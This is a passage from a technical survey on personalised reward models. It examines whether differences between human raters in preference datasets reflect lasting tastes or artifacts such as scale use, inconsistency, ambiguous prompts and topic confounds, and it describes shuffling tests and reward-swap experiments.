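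Inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people whose scores varied more within a topic also gave lower harm scores on average (a correlation of −0.65). An algorithm might mistake these people for a permissive type. However, the prompts within a topic differ, so some of the variation may reflect real differences in harm. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, which allows a cleaner test of consistency. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

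### Scale use

Some people give most answers 80 out of 100, while others rarely go above 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the score that person $j$ gives answer $i$ as

$$s_{ji} = a_j\, r_i + b_j + \text{error},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score from a shared reward model. The offset $b_j$ measures how generous the person is, and the slope $a_j$ measures how strongly their scores respond to the reward.

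Estimates of these numbers are unreliable when a person has given only a few ratings, so Raj shrinks each person's estimates towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $V$ is the variance of the estimation error. Raj's figures for PRISM imply that people's offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Shrinkage preserves about 56% of a person's estimated deviation from the average offset if they have given six ratings, and about 91% if they have given 50.

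For 1,394 PRISM participants, this reduced the typical error in predicted scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%, compared with using one slope and offset for everybody. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with both methods. The reason is simple algebra:

$$(a_j r_A + b_j) - (a_j r_B + b_j) = a_j\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The offset cancels out, and a positive slope leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and a similar improvement appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the answers. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing how generously each person rates.

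In score data, differences in how people use the scale could produce apparent types, such as harsh and generous raters, and modeling these differences could improve predictions of the scores. It can't directly improve predictions of which of two answers a person prefers when that person scored both. Scale use can still affect which pairs enter a dataset. If researchers discard pairs with small score gaps, people who use a narrow range of scores lose more of their pairs.

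### Unclear prompts, different readings and low effort

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. It didn't count cases with only ties or slight preferences as disagreement. By this measure, people disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some people clearly preferred one answer and others clearly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

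The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one cause per pair. The table leaves out causes that account for 5% or less in both datasets.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
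| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual preferences, but they classified pairs of answers and did not track individual raters across pairs. A disagreement about length may therefore reflect lasting tastes or just what each person wanted on that occasion, and only lasting tastes would help a personalised model.

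Raters can also disagree because a prompt is unclear. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt. If people's readings of such requests vary at random, the disagreement doesn't create types or let a personalised model predict ratings more accurately. But if some people habitually take requests more literally than others, a personalised model could learn this habit.

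Raters can also interpret their instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If each applied their own definition consistently, a model might find three apparent types and predict labels more accurately, even though clearer instructions might have removed the disagreement. In related research on hate speech, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns of response to the rating questions varied with age and personality.

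*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups these causes into features of the data, the task and the raters, and notes that they can interact. For instance, different groups of people may interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

Raters who make little effort and click at random only add inconsistency. But a tired rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it would look like someone who enjoys detail, and a personalised model would predict that rater's labels very well. Inattention probably doesn't explain all the inconsistency in real data, since Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency even among raters who pass attention checks.

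### Different prompts

Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, differences between people are mixed up with differences between topics. Suppose everybody likes long answers to medical questions and short answers to trivia questions. Someone who asks only about medicine will choose long answers, and someone who asks only about trivia will choose short ones. They look like two types but have the same reward function. A personalised model would beat a pooled model unless the pooled model had learned that the preferred length depends on the topic.

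Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured a similar effect in sorting news articles into 15 categories. Their model received six other articles from the same user's history, and replacing these with a random user's articles reduced accuracy by 10.1 points. Most of this drop seems to come from the articles' categories rather than anything more specific to the user. When the model received only the six articles' category labels, using a random user's labels still reduced accuracy by 8.7 points. When the researchers replaced the history with other people's articles, matched by category and similar in wording, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

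In the P-GenRM experiment described earlier, accuracy fell by about 7 to 8 points when the model used similar people's histories instead of the person's own. Some of that drop could also come from a mismatch in topics.

### Repeating and shuffling labels

To separate random choices from lasting preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having each person label 5% to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is still a small number for judging an individual. If someone gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

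Repeats can't show whether a rater consistently misreads the instructions or habitually chooses the longer answer. The repeats in PRISM also arose by accident, and 18 of the 44 inconsistent cases involve greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges, so these repeats provide little evidence of how consistent people are when they care about the answer.

Showing many people the same pairs removes differences in topic and lets researchers shuffle the raters' identities. Suppose four people each judge the same four pairs, choosing between a long answer and a short one.

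| Pair | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Long | Short | Short |
| 2 | Long | Long | Short | Short |
| 3 | Long | Long | Short | Short |
| 4 | Long | Short | Long | Short |
| Long answers chosen | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

People chose two long answers on average. The sum of their squared distances from this average, $4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10$, measures how much they differ.

We can compare this with chance by keeping the two "long" and two "short" labels for each pair but assigning them to the four people at random. There are six ways to do this for each pair, and $6^4 = 1{,}296$ ways for all four pairs. Across these arrangements, the measure averages 4 and is 10 or more in 102 of them (7.9%), so the pattern in the table could easily be chance. If pair 4 had split the same way as the others, the measure would be 16, which only 6 of the 1,296 arrangements reach (0.5%).

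Shuffling preserves each pair's topic, its answers and the number of votes for each answer. It breaks only the link between one person's labels on different pairs. A value far above the shuffled ones is evidence that people differ in ways that carry over from pair to pair. But tastes for length that vary continuously across people would also produce such a value, and so would a habit of choosing the longer answer without reading.

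Labels have to be shuffled within each pair of answers, because shuffling them across a whole dataset would make differences in topic look like differences between people. The test is impossible on PRISM, because no two participants judged the same answers, but possible on the shared prompts in Community Alignment.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) applied a test of this kind to people's written explanations for their labels. In one dataset, 15 of 20 features of the explanations differed between people by more than shuffling could explain, as did 18 of 20 in another, though most of the differences were small. This is good evidence that people differ consistently in how they explain themselves, but their preferences might be less distinctive.

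### Predicting choices on new topics

If a model has learned someone's general tastes, it should also predict their choices on topics missing from their history. Romanova and colleagues compared the same model with access to a user's history and with that access blocked. Access raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the new article's category appeared in the history, and lowered it by 0.7 points when it didn't.

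Raj ran a weaker version of this check on PRISM, predicting scores in conversations that the method had not used to estimate a person's slope and offset. The error reduction fell from 8.6% to 5.9%, so about a third of the gain depended on having other ratings from the same conversation. The rest may still depend partly on topic, since people can return to the same subject in a new conversation.

### Swapping people's reward models

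Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested on human preference labels whether a person's own reward function predicts their choices better than someone else's. They describe each prompt and answer with a list of numbers, $e(x,y)$, from a pretrained reward model. Person $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}(v + d_u),$$

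where $v$ contains weights shared by everybody and $d_u$ contains that person's adjustments.

The Community Alignment sample had 200 people, with a median of 225 pairs each. The method predicted their choices about three points better than the pretrained reward model, but removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own reward function did about as well as a randomly chosen person's. Among simulated users with planted differences, a user's own function did 40 points better than a randomly chosen user's.

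Learning adjustments for 60 new people didn't help either. With five labelled pairs per person, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights alone, and with 50 pairs it was 0.5 points lower.

Eldagla and colleagues also found that the code released with LoRe added brackets and quotation marks to rejected answers but not to preferred ones, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. After they corrected this error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They attribute the higher published results to the error, based on correspondence with the LoRe team. The published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, so it is unclear how much the error affected each figure, but LoRe's ten-point gain is no longer good evidence that personalisation works on human labels.

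To check whether PRISM has enough data per person, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences for two groups in its lists of numbers, with 15 pairs per person. The personal reward functions then scored 88%, compared with 57% for a single shared one. If PRISM's participants were split this strongly, and the lists of numbers captured their disagreement, the method should have detected the two groups.

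The second condition may not hold, because the model that produces the numbers was trained to score answers for people in general. It may not represent everything individuals disagree about, such as which tone they prefer. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers planted the artificial preferences directly in those numbers. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences could still exist in the data.
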